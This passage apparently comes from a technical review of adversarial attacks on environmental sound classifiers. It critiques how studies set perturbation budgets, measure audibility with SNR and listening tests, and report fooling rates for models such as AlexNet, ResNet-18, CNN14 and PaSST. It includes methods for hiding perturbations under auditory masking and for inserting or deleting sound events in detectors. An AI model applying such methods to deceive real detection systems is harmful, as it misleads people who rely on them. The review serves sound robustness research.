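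The larger difficulty is the budget. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues use the term for all the attacker's settings, including the number of iterations and search steps as well as the size of the perturbation. They gave every attack as much budget as it needed to push the AUC score above 0.9. Esmaeilpour and colleagues use the same threshold when they compare how demanding attacks are. Their main tables average the scores over a range of budgets, and for FGSM that range started at 0.001 and had no fixed upper limit.

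Any classifier fails if the perturbation can be large enough. With no limit, an attacker could replace a dog bark with a recording of rain, and "rain" would be the correct label. A fooling rate above 90% in these experiments is therefore largely a result of how the researchers set the attack budget. It isn't equivalent to a robust accuracy below 10%, because robust accuracy is measured at one fixed limit. Researchers can still use the experiments to compare the budgets needed to reach the same fooling rate on different models or spectrogram types.

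Esmaeilpour and colleagues measure the attacker's effort by the number of gradient computations per batch of clips. This has some practical meaning, since an attack that takes a thousand times as long is less convenient. But a high count doesn't imply a large perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses many gradients to search for a small perturbation, while FGSM uses only one gradient whatever the perturbation's size.

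The attack is also fairly quick in absolute terms. The Carlini-Wagner method averaged 2,008 gradient computations on ESC-10, which would take about four minutes at the speed of Bhattacharya and colleagues' attack using the same method. Someone preparing a single recording in advance could easily wait that long.

A high gradient count can also be a sign of masked gradients. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four programs that remove background noise from speech. One resisted the attacks better than the others, but only because its gradients grew too large to be of much use. The researchers warn that attackers can usually get round this. They gave every attack about an hour on the same type of graphics processor and a fixed limit on how audible the perturbation could be, then measured the damage. They compared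 attacks over equal time because they argue that a slow model really is harder to attack. This method accounts for computation more informatively than a gradient count alone, and the limit on audibility makes the results much closer to robust accuracy.

A few sound studies do fix the maximum size of the perturbation. Heinrich and colleagues tested bird sound classifiers at five limits between 0.001 and 0.2, using ten steps of PGD from one random start. They report a Performance Robustness Score, which measures how much performance a model retains under attack, with 1 meaning virtually no loss. Their test comes close to the image standard, although a single run of PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack. The limits are still hard to compare with those for images, because the researchers first rescaled the spectrograms so that one unit is one standard deviation. If the standard deviation were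 15 decibels, a limit of 0.2 would allow a change of 3 decibels.

### Why 8/255 is a large change in a spectrogram

A limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change each pixel of a photograph by up to about 3% of the range from black to white. A log-mel spectrogram has a logarithmic scale, so the same limit would let the attacker multiply or divide the strength of the sound at each point by a large factor.

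Suppose the spectrogram covers 80 decibels, a common setting, and the program scales this range to between 0 and 1. A change of 8/255 is then

(8/255) × 80 dB ≈ 2.5 dB

A change of 2.5 decibels multiplies or divides the amplitude by 10^(2.5/20), or about 1.33, so each entry can become about 33% stronger or 25% weaker.

Converting this to a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) also requires assuming that the attack uses its whole budget in every entry, as FGSM does, that all the frequencies in a mel band change by the same factor and keep their original phases, and that the altered array is the spectrogram of an actual sound. The perturbation at each frequency is then a third of the original amplitude where the entry rises and a quarter where it falls. If every entry rises, the SNR is −20 log₁₀(0.33), or about 9.5 dB. If every entry falls, it is about 12 dB. An even mixture gives about 10.6 dB.

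| Change in each entry | In decibels | Change in amplitude | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 2.5 | +33% or −25% | 9.5 to 12 dB |
| 4/255 | 1.3 | +16% or −13% | 16 to 17 dB |
| 1/255 | 0.3 | about 4% either way | 29 dB |
| 0.09/255 | 0.03 | 0.3% either way | 50 dB |

An SNR of 10.6 decibels means that the perturbation has about a twelfth of the recording's power. The white noise that changed 21% of predicted labels in Subramanian and colleagues' test had a hundredth of the recording's power. Copying the image budget would therefore permit changes much stronger than noise that already causes many errors without being designed to.

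At the other end of the range, a perturbation 50 decibels below the original sound has 0.3% of its amplitude. If it is spread over the spectrogram in proportion to the original sound, it changes each entry by less than a tenth of a grey level, which is too little to store in an 8-bit image.

The SNRs in the table depend on its assumptions. If the decibel range is narrower, 8/255 is a smaller change. Most altered spectrograms do not match any sound exactly, and converting one to sound removes part of the change, so the real SNR may be higher than the table shows. The least reliable assumption is that the perturbation is spread in proportion to the original strengths, because an attack on the waveform can put its energy at any time or frequency.

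Suppose the quiet parts of the spectrogram lie at −80 decibels relative to the loudest entry, and an attacker raises one entry in a hundred from there to −50. Those entries change by 30 decibels, or about 96/255 of the 80-decibel range, which is twelve times the image budget of 8/255. If the recording's average power is 20 decibels below the peak, the SNR is still about 50 decibels. The same SNR can therefore result from a tiny change to every entry or a huge change to a few, so no single number converts a limit on the spectrogram into a limit on the sound.

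### What signal-to-noise ratio misses

For a recording x and a perturbation v, the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = 10 log₁₀( P(x) / P(v) )

where P is the average power over the whole clip. Every extra 10 decibels means a tenth of the perturbation power. Unlike a budget in pixel units, SNR has the same meaning whatever front end the classifier uses, and turning the whole recording up or down doesn't affect it.

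SNR's weakness is that it averages power over the whole clip. If a dog barks for half a second in a five-second clip, the bark's power is about ten times the clip's average, so a steady hiss added by an attacker at an SNR of 30 decibels is 40 decibels below the bark. But if the rest of the clip is 60 decibels below the bark, the hiss is 20 decibels louder than that background, and a listener would probably notice it. In a recording of steady rain, a hiss at the same SNR would stay well below the rain throughout.

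Vadillo and Santana tested how well such measures match what people hear. They attacked a small convolutional network that used MFCCs to recognise spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop". For each command they computed universal perturbations, which are fixed sounds that each fool the network on many recordings of that command. They chose universal perturbations because the ones they made for single recordings with DeepFool seemed clearly inaudible in preliminary trials, and universal ones have to be louder.

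Earlier speech studies often compared the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording, and treated a difference of −32 decibels or lower as acceptable. By that measure, the perturbations averaged below −40 decibels for every class except silence, and about 90% or more of the recordings in each of those classes met the threshold.

Vadillo and Santana then separated each recording into the stretch with 95% of its energy, which is roughly the spoken word, and the background around it. They also compared average amplitudes instead of peaks. By this measure, the difference in the background exceeded the −32 decibel threshold in the great majority of recordings and −20 decibels in about half. A demonstration page for the study, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, includes a perturbation measured at −32 decibels by the usual method and −7 by theirs.

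Eighteen people then took an ABX listening test, in which a person hears a clean version and an altered version of a recording, followed by a third clip that is one of the two, and has to identify which. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The listeners were right in 97.2% of 36 trials with quiet recordings and 91.7% with recordings of medium loudness. They were right in only 55.6% with loud recordings, which could easily be chance. The sample is small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the loud recordings runs from 38% to 72%.

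The listeners also rated how natural single clips sounded, without a clean copy for comparison. They gave one of the two highest ratings to 65.5% of clean clips and 33% of adversarial ones. They still understood the commands. Only 13 of 216 answers were wrong, and nine of those were about clean clips. By the usual definition, these perturbations still count as adversarial examples, even though they are audible.

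The results come from speech and a loud type of perturbation, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to environmental sounds. The effect of quiet stretches probably carries over, at least to short sounds such as dog barks and door knocks. In a news item from the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo said that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures and a general formula for what people hear remains an open problem.

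One partial remedy is to compute the SNR for each short segment and average the results, so that a noisy pause counts as much as a loud bark. *Dompteur* (2021), a study of speech recognition, uses this segmental SNR to approximate perceived quality, but still checks it with a listening test. Segmental SNR accounts for changes over time, but not for the perturbation's frequencies.

### Masking and listening tests

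Frequency matters because a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies harder or impossible to hear, an effect called auditory masking. Masking also affects sounds shortly before and after the loud one. A faint tone that is obvious in silence can become inaudible during a siren of similar pitch, yet remain audible if its pitch is much higher or lower.

Psychoacoustic models, developed for audio compression formats such as MP3, estimate this effect. For each frequency in each short window, they compute a masking threshold, the level below which an added sound should be inaudible. An attacker can use these thresholds as limits that allow a larger perturbation where the recording is loud than where it is quiet. Schwarzer and colleagues apply the limits after each step of PGD by reducing any part of the perturbation that exceeds its threshold, without changing its phase.

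A spectrogram picture gives a poor idea of masking. A slightly lighter patch in a dark area looks like a small change, but a listener may hear it as a new noise in what used to be silence. Conversely, a change beside a bright stripe may be visible on close inspection but inaudible because the loud sound that the stripe represents masks it. Esmaeilpour and colleagues describe their adversarial spectrograms as visually very similar to the originals, but this doesn't establish that sounds made from the two sets of spectrograms would be hard to tell apart.

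Even masking thresholds are only estimates, and people sometimes hear perturbations that satisfy them. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes perturbations designed to keep working after simulated playback in a room. Listeners reported noise in 6% of clean clips, 83% of adversarial clips made using masking thresholds, and 100% of those made without them. Because of such results, Schwarzer and colleagues lowered all their thresholds by at least 12 decibels. Audio and multimedia experts generally could not hear the resulting noise in an ABX test, although this varied between people and clips.

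Making a system transcribe a chosen sentence or ruining a denoiser's output is harder than changing one label. Schwarzer and colleagues note that, in easier tasks such as verifying who is speaking, user studies suggest a simple norm limit can be enough to keep perturbations inaudible. Untargeted attacks on environmental sound classifiers may well be among the easier tasks, but listening tests on such sounds are needed to confirm this.

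There is a little evidence from birdsong. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) hid commands to a speech recogniser in speech, music and birdsong. Listeners with headphones in a soundproofed room rated each version against the original in a MUSHRA test, which compares several versions of one clip on a 100-point scale. They usually preferred the original, but for one of the three bird recordings they often gave the masked perturbation more than 80 points, about as many as the original. A busy, high-pitched recording may mask a perturbation well, but one clip is not enough to show this. Vadillo and Santana also point out that MUSHRA suits moderate losses of quality better than the very small ones that an adversarial example should cause.

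*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports a larger test, in which 200 volunteers judged the similarity of 18,000 pairs of original and perturbed music clips. It uses their answers to check existing formulas and to argue for a measure trained on human judgements. No comparable test seems to exist for environmental sounds.

Online tests are cheaper but offer less control over listeners' headphones, volume and hearing. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) therefore uses paid online listeners only to judge whether a clip is plausible, not whether the perturbation is inaudible. Plausibility may be the more relevant test for many environmental sounds, because someone checking a street recording has no clean copy to compare it with and could mistake a faint hiss for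 wind or the noise of a cheap microphone.

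## Attack results on ESC-10, ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K

An attacker who stays within the standard perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 can make an undefended image classifier misclassify every test image. Attacks on environmental sound classifiers have also reached success rates above 90% on all three benchmarks, but most of those rates come from attacks with no fixed limit on the perturbation. When researchers did set a limit, the effect ranged from almost none to nearly total, depending on the limit, the recordings and the network.

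### AlexNet and GoogLeNet

In their 2019 study, Esmaeilpour and colleagues trained AlexNet and GoogLeNet on two kinds of input. They called the first a pooled spectrogram:

pooled = clip( Fourier + MFCC + CRP, [0, 1] )

A cross recurrence plot (CRP) is a picture that marks pairs of moments when a signal is in a similar state. The program adds the three pictures entry by entry and clips the sums to the range from 0 to 1. A row stands for a frequency in the first picture, a cosine coefficient in the second and a moment in time in the third. An attacker who changes one entry of the sum therefore doesn't make any particular frequency louder, and there is no obvious way to turn the result back into sound.

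The second input was a wavelet spectrogram with 256 frequency bins. The researchers plotted each spectrogram on three strength scales and in three colour schemes, sharpened it, halved its dimensions and smoothed it with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from images.

They then used each of four attacks to make one adversarial example per clip. FGSM and Carlini-Wagner targeted a random wrong label, while any wrong label counted as a success for the two versions of BIM. The table gives the fooling rates for AlexNet.

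| Dataset and input | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM-a | BIM-b | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-10, pooled | 82.5% | 94.0% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.7% |
| ESC-10, wavelet | 82.9% | 93.4% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| ESC-50, pooled | 64.1% | 95.6% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| ESC-50, wavelet | 66.4% | 95.8% | 94.1% | 92.5% | 94.1% |
| UrbanSound8K, pooled | 90.1% | 93.2% | 95.3% | 91.2% | 93.6% |
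| UrbanSound8K, wavelet | 90.1% | 93.0% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 93.8% |

GoogLeNet's clean accuracy on pooled spectrograms was 83.2% on ESC-10, 71.4% on ESC-50 and 91.1% on UrbanSound8K, and its fooling rates were also between about 90% and 97%. Smoothing the wavelet spectrograms made little difference to either network.

ESC-50 looks like the easiest dataset to attack mostly because fooling rates include clips the model already misclassified. With pooled input, AlexNet misclassified 36% of ESC-50 clips before any attack, compared with 10% of UrbanSound8K clips. The differences between datasets nearly disappear if we count only the clips AlexNet originally classified correctly and assume that the attacks never corrected a mistake. On average, AlexNet still labelled between 6% and 9% of those clips correctly under attack, whichever dataset and input it used.

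A fooling rate just above 90% is also less impressive when there are only ten classes. If an attack wiped out the sound and the network put every ESC-10 clip into the same class, the network would still be right about 10% of the time, so the fooling rate would be about 90%. The ten-class results alone are therefore not enough to tell a precise attack from one that destroys the recording.

The perturbations may have been large. Averaged over the six rows, FGSM fooled AlexNet 94.2% of the time and BIM-b 92.7%. With equal budgets, one would expect the iterative attack to do at least as well as FGSM, as it did in the image experiments of Kurakin and colleagues. The simplest explanation is that FGSM had a large ε here, but this is a guess, because the 2019 study describes ε only as a constant that an optimisation scheme can set.

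Before computing the spectrograms, the researchers made seven extra copies of every recording by speeding it up or slowing it down, with factors from 0.5 to 1.75, and they then tested with five-fold cross-validation. If they had assigned the copies to folds at random, nearly every test clip would have had an altered copy of itself in the training data, which could have inflated the clean accuracies.

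The ESC-50 scores don't appear to be inflated by excerpts of the same recording appearing in both training and testing. GoogLeNet's 71.4% and AlexNet's 64.1% are both slightly below the scores that Boddapati and colleagues reported for the same networks, whereas such a leak should have raised them. AlexNet's 90.1% on UrbanSound8K is more doubtful, and may be partly due to this kind of overlap. A fine-tuned CNN14, a stronger network trained on far more sound, reached only 86.2% when Bhattacharya and colleagues tested it on one of the official folds. A comparison with one fold can't settle this, especially as Bhattacharya's group retrained only the later layers of CNN14.

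These classifiers are weak by present standards. *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that an audio-language model, which matches recordings with written phrases such as "the sound of a dog", can now reach 82% to 91% accuracy on ESC-50 without training on its labels. Also using the structure of the unlabelled test recordings raises this to 96.2%.

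### ResNet-18 with different front ends

In a later study, *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (preprint 2020, final version 2022), the same group (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich) tested whether the choice of spectrogram affects vulnerability. They chose ResNet-18 because it was more accurate than AlexNet and GoogLeNet and had fewer parameters. They trained it separately on each kind of spectrogram and attacked every version with FGSM, BIM-a, BIM-b, DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner.

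They varied the settings within each kind as well:

- For MFCCs, they tried sampling rates from 8 to 24 kHz and kept 13, 20 or 40 coefficients per frame.
- For plain Fourier spectrograms, they tried windows of 2,048, 1,024 and 512 samples.
- For wavelets, they compared three shapes of ripple, known as Haar, Mexican hat and complex Morlet, at sampling rates of 8 and 16 kHz.

These settings change what the network can learn from. Sampling at 8 kHz removes all frequencies above 4 kHz, including much of the detail in hisses, clicks and high birdsong. In Esmaeilpour and colleagues' 2022 results, the wavelet models for ESC-50 did best at 16 kHz, although the paper's text gives 8 kHz as the best rate.

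Shortening the windows from 2,048 samples to 512 reduces the number of frequencies from 1,025 to 257. The default step between windows is also 512 samples, so the shortest windows don't overlap, and neighbouring columns of the spectrogram constrain each other much less. Esmaeilpour and colleagues found that some spectrogram settings considerably changed the number of gradient computations an attack needed, though this number doesn't measure the size of the perturbation.

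Wavelets gave the best accuracy on ESC-10, at 85.67% compared with 73.23% for MFCCs. Under FGSM, wavelets also had a slightly lower AUC-based fooling score, at 0.946 compared with 0.982. If these scores are roughly the shares of attacks that succeeded, the wavelet model classified about 5% of the adversarial spectrograms correctly and the MFCC model about 2%.

The wavelet model's higher initial accuracy doesn't fully explain its advantage. Of the clips each model originally classified correctly, FGSM made the MFCC model misclassify about 97.5% and the wavelet model 93.7%. Attacks on the wavelet models also needed more gradient computations than attacks on the other two kinds.

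Still, the difference of 0.036 is small. The preprint describes adding four pitch-shifted copies of each recording, which turns the 400 clips of ESC-10 into 2,000. A 30% test set would then contain about 600 spectrograms, so the gap corresponds to about 22 of them, and several of those may be versions of the same clip. The budgets also had no fixed upper limit, and extending their range would push both average scores towards 1 and shrink the gap.

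The data split is a more serious problem here than in the 2019 study. The researchers made the pitch-shifted copies before dividing the data, and the paper doesn't say whether they kept copies in the same set as their original. If they divided everything at random, the chance that all four other versions of a test clip were also in the test set was 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. More than 99% of test clips would then have had another version in the training data.

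This would inflate clean accuracy. It might also affect the comparison between front ends, because an MFCC array omits fine detail that could help a network recognise a particular recording. Wavelet and Fourier spectrograms keep more of that detail, so their models could gain more from a leak. The effect on fooling scores is harder to predict. A network might be more confident about clips it had partly seen before, which could make them harder to attack.

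An accuracy of about 86% on ESC-10 doesn't suggest a large leak between training and test clips, but one is still possible. Using the official folds and augmenting only the training clips would remove the doubt.

### Are more accurate models easier to fool?

Esmaeilpour and colleagues conclude that more accurate models have higher fooling rates on average. If this were true, making a sound classifier more accurate would also tend to make it easier to attack.

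Among different settings of one kind of spectrogram, higher accuracy is loosely associated with a higher fooling rate. The researchers' way of counting should give more accurate models a lower fooling rate, all else being equal, because they start with fewer mistakes. This makes the association somewhat more credible.

The pattern does not hold across different kinds of spectrogram. Wavelet models were the most accurate on average and slightly harder to fool than MFCC models. Attacking them also took more computation, which the group reports as one of its main findings. On this evidence, choosing wavelets over MFCCs would improve accuracy without reducing robustness.

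The 2019 results don't support the claim either. GoogLeNet was more accurate on UrbanSound8K with pooled spectrograms than with wavelets (91.1% against 86.9%), but its average fooling rate was about a percentage point lower. AlexNet was least accurate on ESC-50, where its fooling rates were highest, but the earlier correction for existing mistakes suggests that much of the difference in its fooling rates comes from how the rate is defined.

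Image classifiers show a similar but distinct trade-off, in which training a network to resist attacks usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. This doesn't imply that, of two networks trained without this defence, the more accurate one is easier to fool. That is hard to test at the usual perturbation budget, because attacks remove nearly all of such networks' accuracy.

A better test would compare the smallest perturbation that fools each model, which DeepFool estimates, or attack every model with the same perturbation budget, set small enough that some models still resist the attack. Until someone does this for environmental sounds, the inverse relationship is best treated as a weak pattern within one study.

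### One gain for each frequency band

Dettmer and colleagues gave their attacker much less freedom. The attacker chooses one gain for each mel band and applies it to the whole clip, rather than changing each spectrogram entry separately. In a dog recording, the attack might strengthen everything around 500 Hz and weaken everything around 3,000 Hz, but it can't alter one bark and leave the next alone.

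The filter is a list of gains h, one for each band i, and the altered spectrogram is

x′[i, j] = hᵢ · x[i, j]

where j counts the time frames. At the start every gain is 1, which changes nothing. At each step, the attack adds up the slopes of the loss L over all the frames in a band and moves that band's gain by a fixed amount α in the direction of the sum:

hᵢ ← clip( hᵢ + α · sign( Σⱼ ∂L/∂x′[i, j] ) )

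Clipping keeps each gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The attack stops when the label changes or it runs out of steps. It is the same as PGD except for the sum over time and the starting point, which isn't random here.

The attacker chooses one number per band, which means 128 numbers for PaSST and 64 for CNN14. In an ordinary attack on the dog bark's spectrogram, the attacker could choose 27,648.

If the entries are powers, an ε of 0.1 lets each band rise or fall by less than half a decibel. At 0.5, a band can gain 1.8 decibels or lose 3. These changes are similar in size to those the image budget of 8/255 allows on an 80-decibel scale, but the filter is far more restricted in form.

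The update rule isn't quite the slope of the loss with respect to the gain. Because a gain multiplies the original sound, the exact slope would weight each entry by its original strength:

∂L/∂hᵢ = Σⱼ x[i, j] · ∂L/∂x′[i, j]

Weighting each frame's slope by its strength can change whether the attack raises or lowers a band's gain. Suppose a band has one loud frame with a strength of 10 and a slope of −0.2, and one quiet frame with a strength of 0.1 and a slope of 0.5. The unweighted sum of the slopes is 0.3, so the attack raises the gain. The weighted sum is −1.95, so lowering the gain would increase the loss. A version using the exact, weighted slope might therefore find stronger filters than those in the published results.

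Dettmer and colleagues trained five copies of each network per dataset, starting from weights learned on AudioSet. For ESC-50, they set aside one fold for testing and one for choosing when to stop training, which left 1,200 clips to learn from. Their split is clear, unlike the one in the ResNet-18 study. During training they varied the volume, shifted clips in time, mixed clips together and hid parts of the spectrograms, all of which usually help a network cope with new recordings.

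The ESC-50 curve plots accuracy, averaged over the five models, against ε from 0 to 1. For both PaSST and CNN14, accuracy falls even at small values of ε. Training with volume changes evidently didn't make the networks robust to changes that differ between frequency bands.

To check whether the gradient helped, the researchers compared their attack with a random search among filters within the same limits. On ESC-50, the gradient-based attack reduced both networks' accuracy significantly more than the random search did, based on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired results. The same was true for spoken commands. On musical instruments, the gradient-based attack had no significant advantage against CNN14.

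ESC-50 was also the most vulnerable of the three datasets. Dettmer and colleagues suggest that its small size may be one reason, and their five models varied more on it than on the larger datasets. The datasets also differ in the number and kind of their classes, so the effect of size alone is uncertain.

At ε = 1, the attacker can set every gain to zero and silence the whole recording. All clips then look identical, and a classifier that gives them all the same label is right on 2% of ESC-50, because its 50 classes are the same size. Neither the gradient-based attack nor random search found this filter reliably, so the measured accuracies are upper limits, and a better search would lower at least some of them. But a silenced dog bark is no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense, because a person wouldn't recognize it either.

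Dettmer and colleagues describe the filters at small ε as hard to notice, and they published sound examples. A constant filter leaves the rhythm of a sound intact, which may be why they find the results more natural than added noise. They haven't run a listening test, but they propose one like Vadillo and Santana's.

The attack uses the worst filter for each clip, which a real change of microphone wouldn't do. Dettmer and colleagues suggest restricting the attack to filters that model particular devices or rooms, which would bring the measured risk closer to the risk in practice.

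### Results with a limited perturbation

Bhattacharya and colleagues attacked CNN14 on UrbanSound8K by changing the audio itself, using FGSM and PGD with a limit of 0.01 on the change to each audio sample. They used eight official folds for training, one for choosing the model and one for testing. They also tested the same network on recordings of ten kinds of urban place from the TAU Urban Acoustic Scenes 2019 dataset. The table shows accuracy under untargeted attacks.

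| Attack | UrbanSound8K | Urban scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.22% | 76.65% |
| FGSM | 48.50% | 13.31% |
| PGD | 43.06% | 6.59% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.70% | 0.31% |
| Codec attack | 0.89% | 0.00% |

The FGSM and PGD rows come closer to the robust accuracy reported in image studies than any of the 2019 or 2022 results. After PGD, CNN14 still correctly classified half of the UrbanSound8K clips it had got right before the attack. But PGD used a very large step size here, and a better-tuned attack would probably leave fewer correct.

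The same limit did far more damage to the urban scenes, possibly because they were quieter. An FGSM perturbation that changes every sample by 0.01 has the same power however loud the recording is. If samples run from −1 to 1, as they usually do, that power is 40 decibels below that of a full-scale signal. A recording with an average amplitude of 0.1 then has an SNR of 20 decibels, while one with an average amplitude of 0.01 is only as strong as the perturbation. A street or park recorded from a distance may well be quieter than a close recording of a drill. Differences in the task could also contribute, since CNN14 was less accurate on the scenes even before the attack.

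The codec attack doesn't have this limit on each sample. It uses an audio codec, a pair of neural networks that compress and rebuild a recording, and changes the compressed version before rebuilding it. Bhattacharya's group limits the size of the change to the compressed version, but a small change there could be loud or quiet in the rebuilt sound. Their targeted version reached the chosen label on 97.17% of UrbanSound8K clips, compared with 92.21% for Carlini-Wagner. They report no signal-to-noise ratio or listening test for either attack. They also don't report how often compressing and rebuilding a clip changes its label without any attack, so the codec itself could cause some of the errors.

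Heinrich and colleagues' attacks on birdsong classifiers show more clearly how performance falls as the perturbation budget, ε, grows. They altered the spectrograms given to two kinds of classifier, ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet. At ε = 0.001, measured in standard deviations, the models lost almost no performance. At 0.05 and above, attacks on the predicted labels left every model with less than 1% of its original performance.

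If one standard deviation were 15 decibels, a change of 0.05 standard deviations would be 0.75 decibels. On an 80-decibel scale, that is about 2.4/255, well under the usual image budget for CIFAR-10. Bird classifiers therefore seem to fail at budgets no larger than those that fool image classifiers, at least when the attacker can change each spectrogram entry separately. This is the closest match to the image results so far, although birds are only a small part of ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K.

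An attacker without access to gradients does much worse. Alexandropoulos (2025), in *Adversarial attacks and robustness in deep neural networks for sound event detection*, tested two black-box searches on ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K. The more effective one was particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate perturbations repeatedly moves towards the best ones found so far. Its highest success rate was 76%, against a fine-tuned AudioCLIP, whose audio network is based on ResNet. That required an SNR of 5 decibels, at which the perturbation has about a third of the recording's power and almost all listeners would hear it.

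At 15 to 20 decibels, the search had a success rate of about 40% to 50% against the more vulnerable models and below 20% against the more robust ones. Plain white noise at 20 decibels achieved 21% in Subramanian and colleagues' test. The models and recordings differ, but the search may have done little more than ordinary noise would against the more robust models. The high fooling rates in the white-box studies depend heavily on access to the gradient.

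### Convolutional networks and transformers

Several image studies have found that vision transformers resist adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks, although another found transformers more vulnerable to attacks that alter a single patch. Results on sound are inconsistent.

Alexandropoulos found PaSST more robust than the fine-tuned AudioCLIP in the black-box tests. The main comparison for white-box attacks is *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection*, in which Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked the log-mel input of four networks trained on AudioSet, with ε = 0.1. AudioSet clips can have several labels, so they measured mean average precision, which is 1 if a model always ranks the correct labels above the wrong ones. For comparison, they also added random noise to the same input.

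| Network | No attack | Random noise | Maximum-norm attack | Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Spectrogram Transformer | 0.411 | 0.248 | 0.260 | 0.263 |
| Convolutional layers, then a transformer | 0.411 | 0.056 | 0.164 | 0.117 |
| Convolutional layers, then a recurrent network | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.082 | 0.144 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.382 | 0.165 | 0.011 | 0.025 |

The pure transformer kept over 60% of its score under both attacks, while ResNet-50 kept only 3% to 7%. Li and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust, though they can't explain why. They also note that the transformer's area under the curve was much worse than that of the other three even without an attack, and say this could cast doubt on its robustness.

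The random noise results are a further reason for doubt, because the noise did more harm than either adversarial attack to every network except ResNet-50. The paper gives the noise level as 0.1 but doesn't specify whether that is the standard deviation or the variance. If it is the standard deviation, the noise was about as strong as the maximum-norm attack, and a computed perturbation should have done much more damage than the noise. That would suggest that the attack failed to find good perturbations for three of the networks, perhaps because of gradient masking. If 0.1 is the variance, the noise was about three times as strong as the attack, and the result is less surprising.

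The Euclidean limit of 0.1 is also puzzling. The input has 64 by 400 entries, or 25,600, so changing each of them by 0.1 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 16, which is 160 times the stated limit. Yet the two attacks did similar damage to the transformer. Li and colleagues may have scaled the Euclidean limit, but as reported, the two columns can't be read as attacks of equal strength.

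An earlier AudioSet experiment gave the opposite order for convolutional and recurrent networks. In *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* (2020), a ResNet fell from 0.352 to 0.214 under a Euclidean attack with ε = 0.3, the smallest drop of the models compared, while a network with recurrent layers fell from 0.356 to 0.183. The researchers suspected that the ResNet's shortcut connections, which carry information past some layers, were obscuring the gradients and making the attack less effective. Because two ResNets gave such different results on the same dataset, the attack setup probably mattered at least as much as the type of network.

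A more recent comparison seems to favour convolutional networks, but it also gives the attacker unequal budgets. In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked sound event detectors, which identify when each sound starts and stops. The attack is designed to insert or delete an event in a three-second stretch, for example to hide the sound of a door opening, without changing the detector's other outputs. It minimises one loss for the chosen stretch and another that penalises changes elsewhere.

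In tests by Su and colleagues, the attack altered 91.8% of the intended output frames for a transformer-based detector and 81.8% for an older detector with convolutional and recurrent layers. But they let it change each audio sample by up to 0.05 for the transformer and only 0.02 for the older detector. The perturbations were therefore considerably stronger relative to the recordings for the transformer, with an average SNR of 13.6 decibels, compared with 20.2 for the older detector.

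## From an altered spectrogram to an altered sound

Unlike an altered photograph, which is still a picture, an altered spectrogram is usually an array that no sound produces. If the classifier accepts only recordings, the attacker has to find a sound whose spectrogram is close to the altered array, and some of the perturbation can be lost in this conversion.

### Why most arrays are not spectrograms

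Because the windows overlap, the 216 windows of the dog bark contain about 442,000 numbers, four times as many as the 110,250 samples. The Fourier transform converts each window into an equal number of values that represent strengths and phases. In the spectrogram of an actual sound, only 110,250 of the 442,000 values can vary independently. An attacker who sets all of them at will is therefore choosing from a far larger set of spectrograms than actual sounds can produce.

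Yatabe (2020), in *Consistent ICA*, a paper on separating mixed sounds, defines consistency with a projection. It turns an array X into a waveform with the inverse transform (iSTFT), then computes the spectrogram of that waveform (STFT):

P(X) = STFT( iSTFT(X) )

If X is consistent, P(X) equals X. Otherwise the inverse transform drops the part of X that no waveform can produce, leaving P(X). In Yatabe's examples, the projection smooths the array. When half the entries of a speech spectrogram are missing at random, it partly fills the gaps from neighbouring entries.

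No sound can brighten a single entry of a spectrogram without changing the entries around it, and the shape of the window determines how far the change has to spread. With Librosa's default window, a click at the centre of one window appears at full amplitude in that window's column and at half amplitude in the columns on either side. It also fills every row, because a click contains all frequencies. A steady tone fills every column and appears at half amplitude in the rows directly above and below its own.

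FGSM doesn't account for this. It raises or lowers each entry by the same amount, depending on the sign of the gradient there, so neighboring entries can move in opposite directions. If these changes were random, the projection would keep only about a quarter of the perturbation's energy, since the waveform has a quarter as many numbers as the array. Gradients aren't random, so the projection may keep more of a computed perturbation, but the attacker can't assume it will keep all of it.

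Without the phases, 221,400 magnitudes remain, still twice the number of samples, so most arrays of magnitudes are inconsistent too. The log-mel spectrogram has only 27,648 entries, fewer than the samples, so counting alone no longer rules out most arrays. Some remain impossible, such as a loud column between two silent ones. The larger problem is that a great many sounds now share each array. *Back to Mel* (2026), a paper on cleaning up noisy speech, describes the mel step as an under-determined mapping. In each window of the dog bark, 128 band strengths replace 1,025 magnitudes, so anyone rebuilding the sound must guess the other 897 numbers before starting on the phases.

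### Is the conversion reversible?

Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2022) call the spectrogram and the waveform "bijectively convertible" and conclude that a black-box attacker can rebuild audio from an adversarial spectrogram without technical difficulty. A bijection would mean that every waveform has its own spectrogram and every array comes from exactly one waveform.

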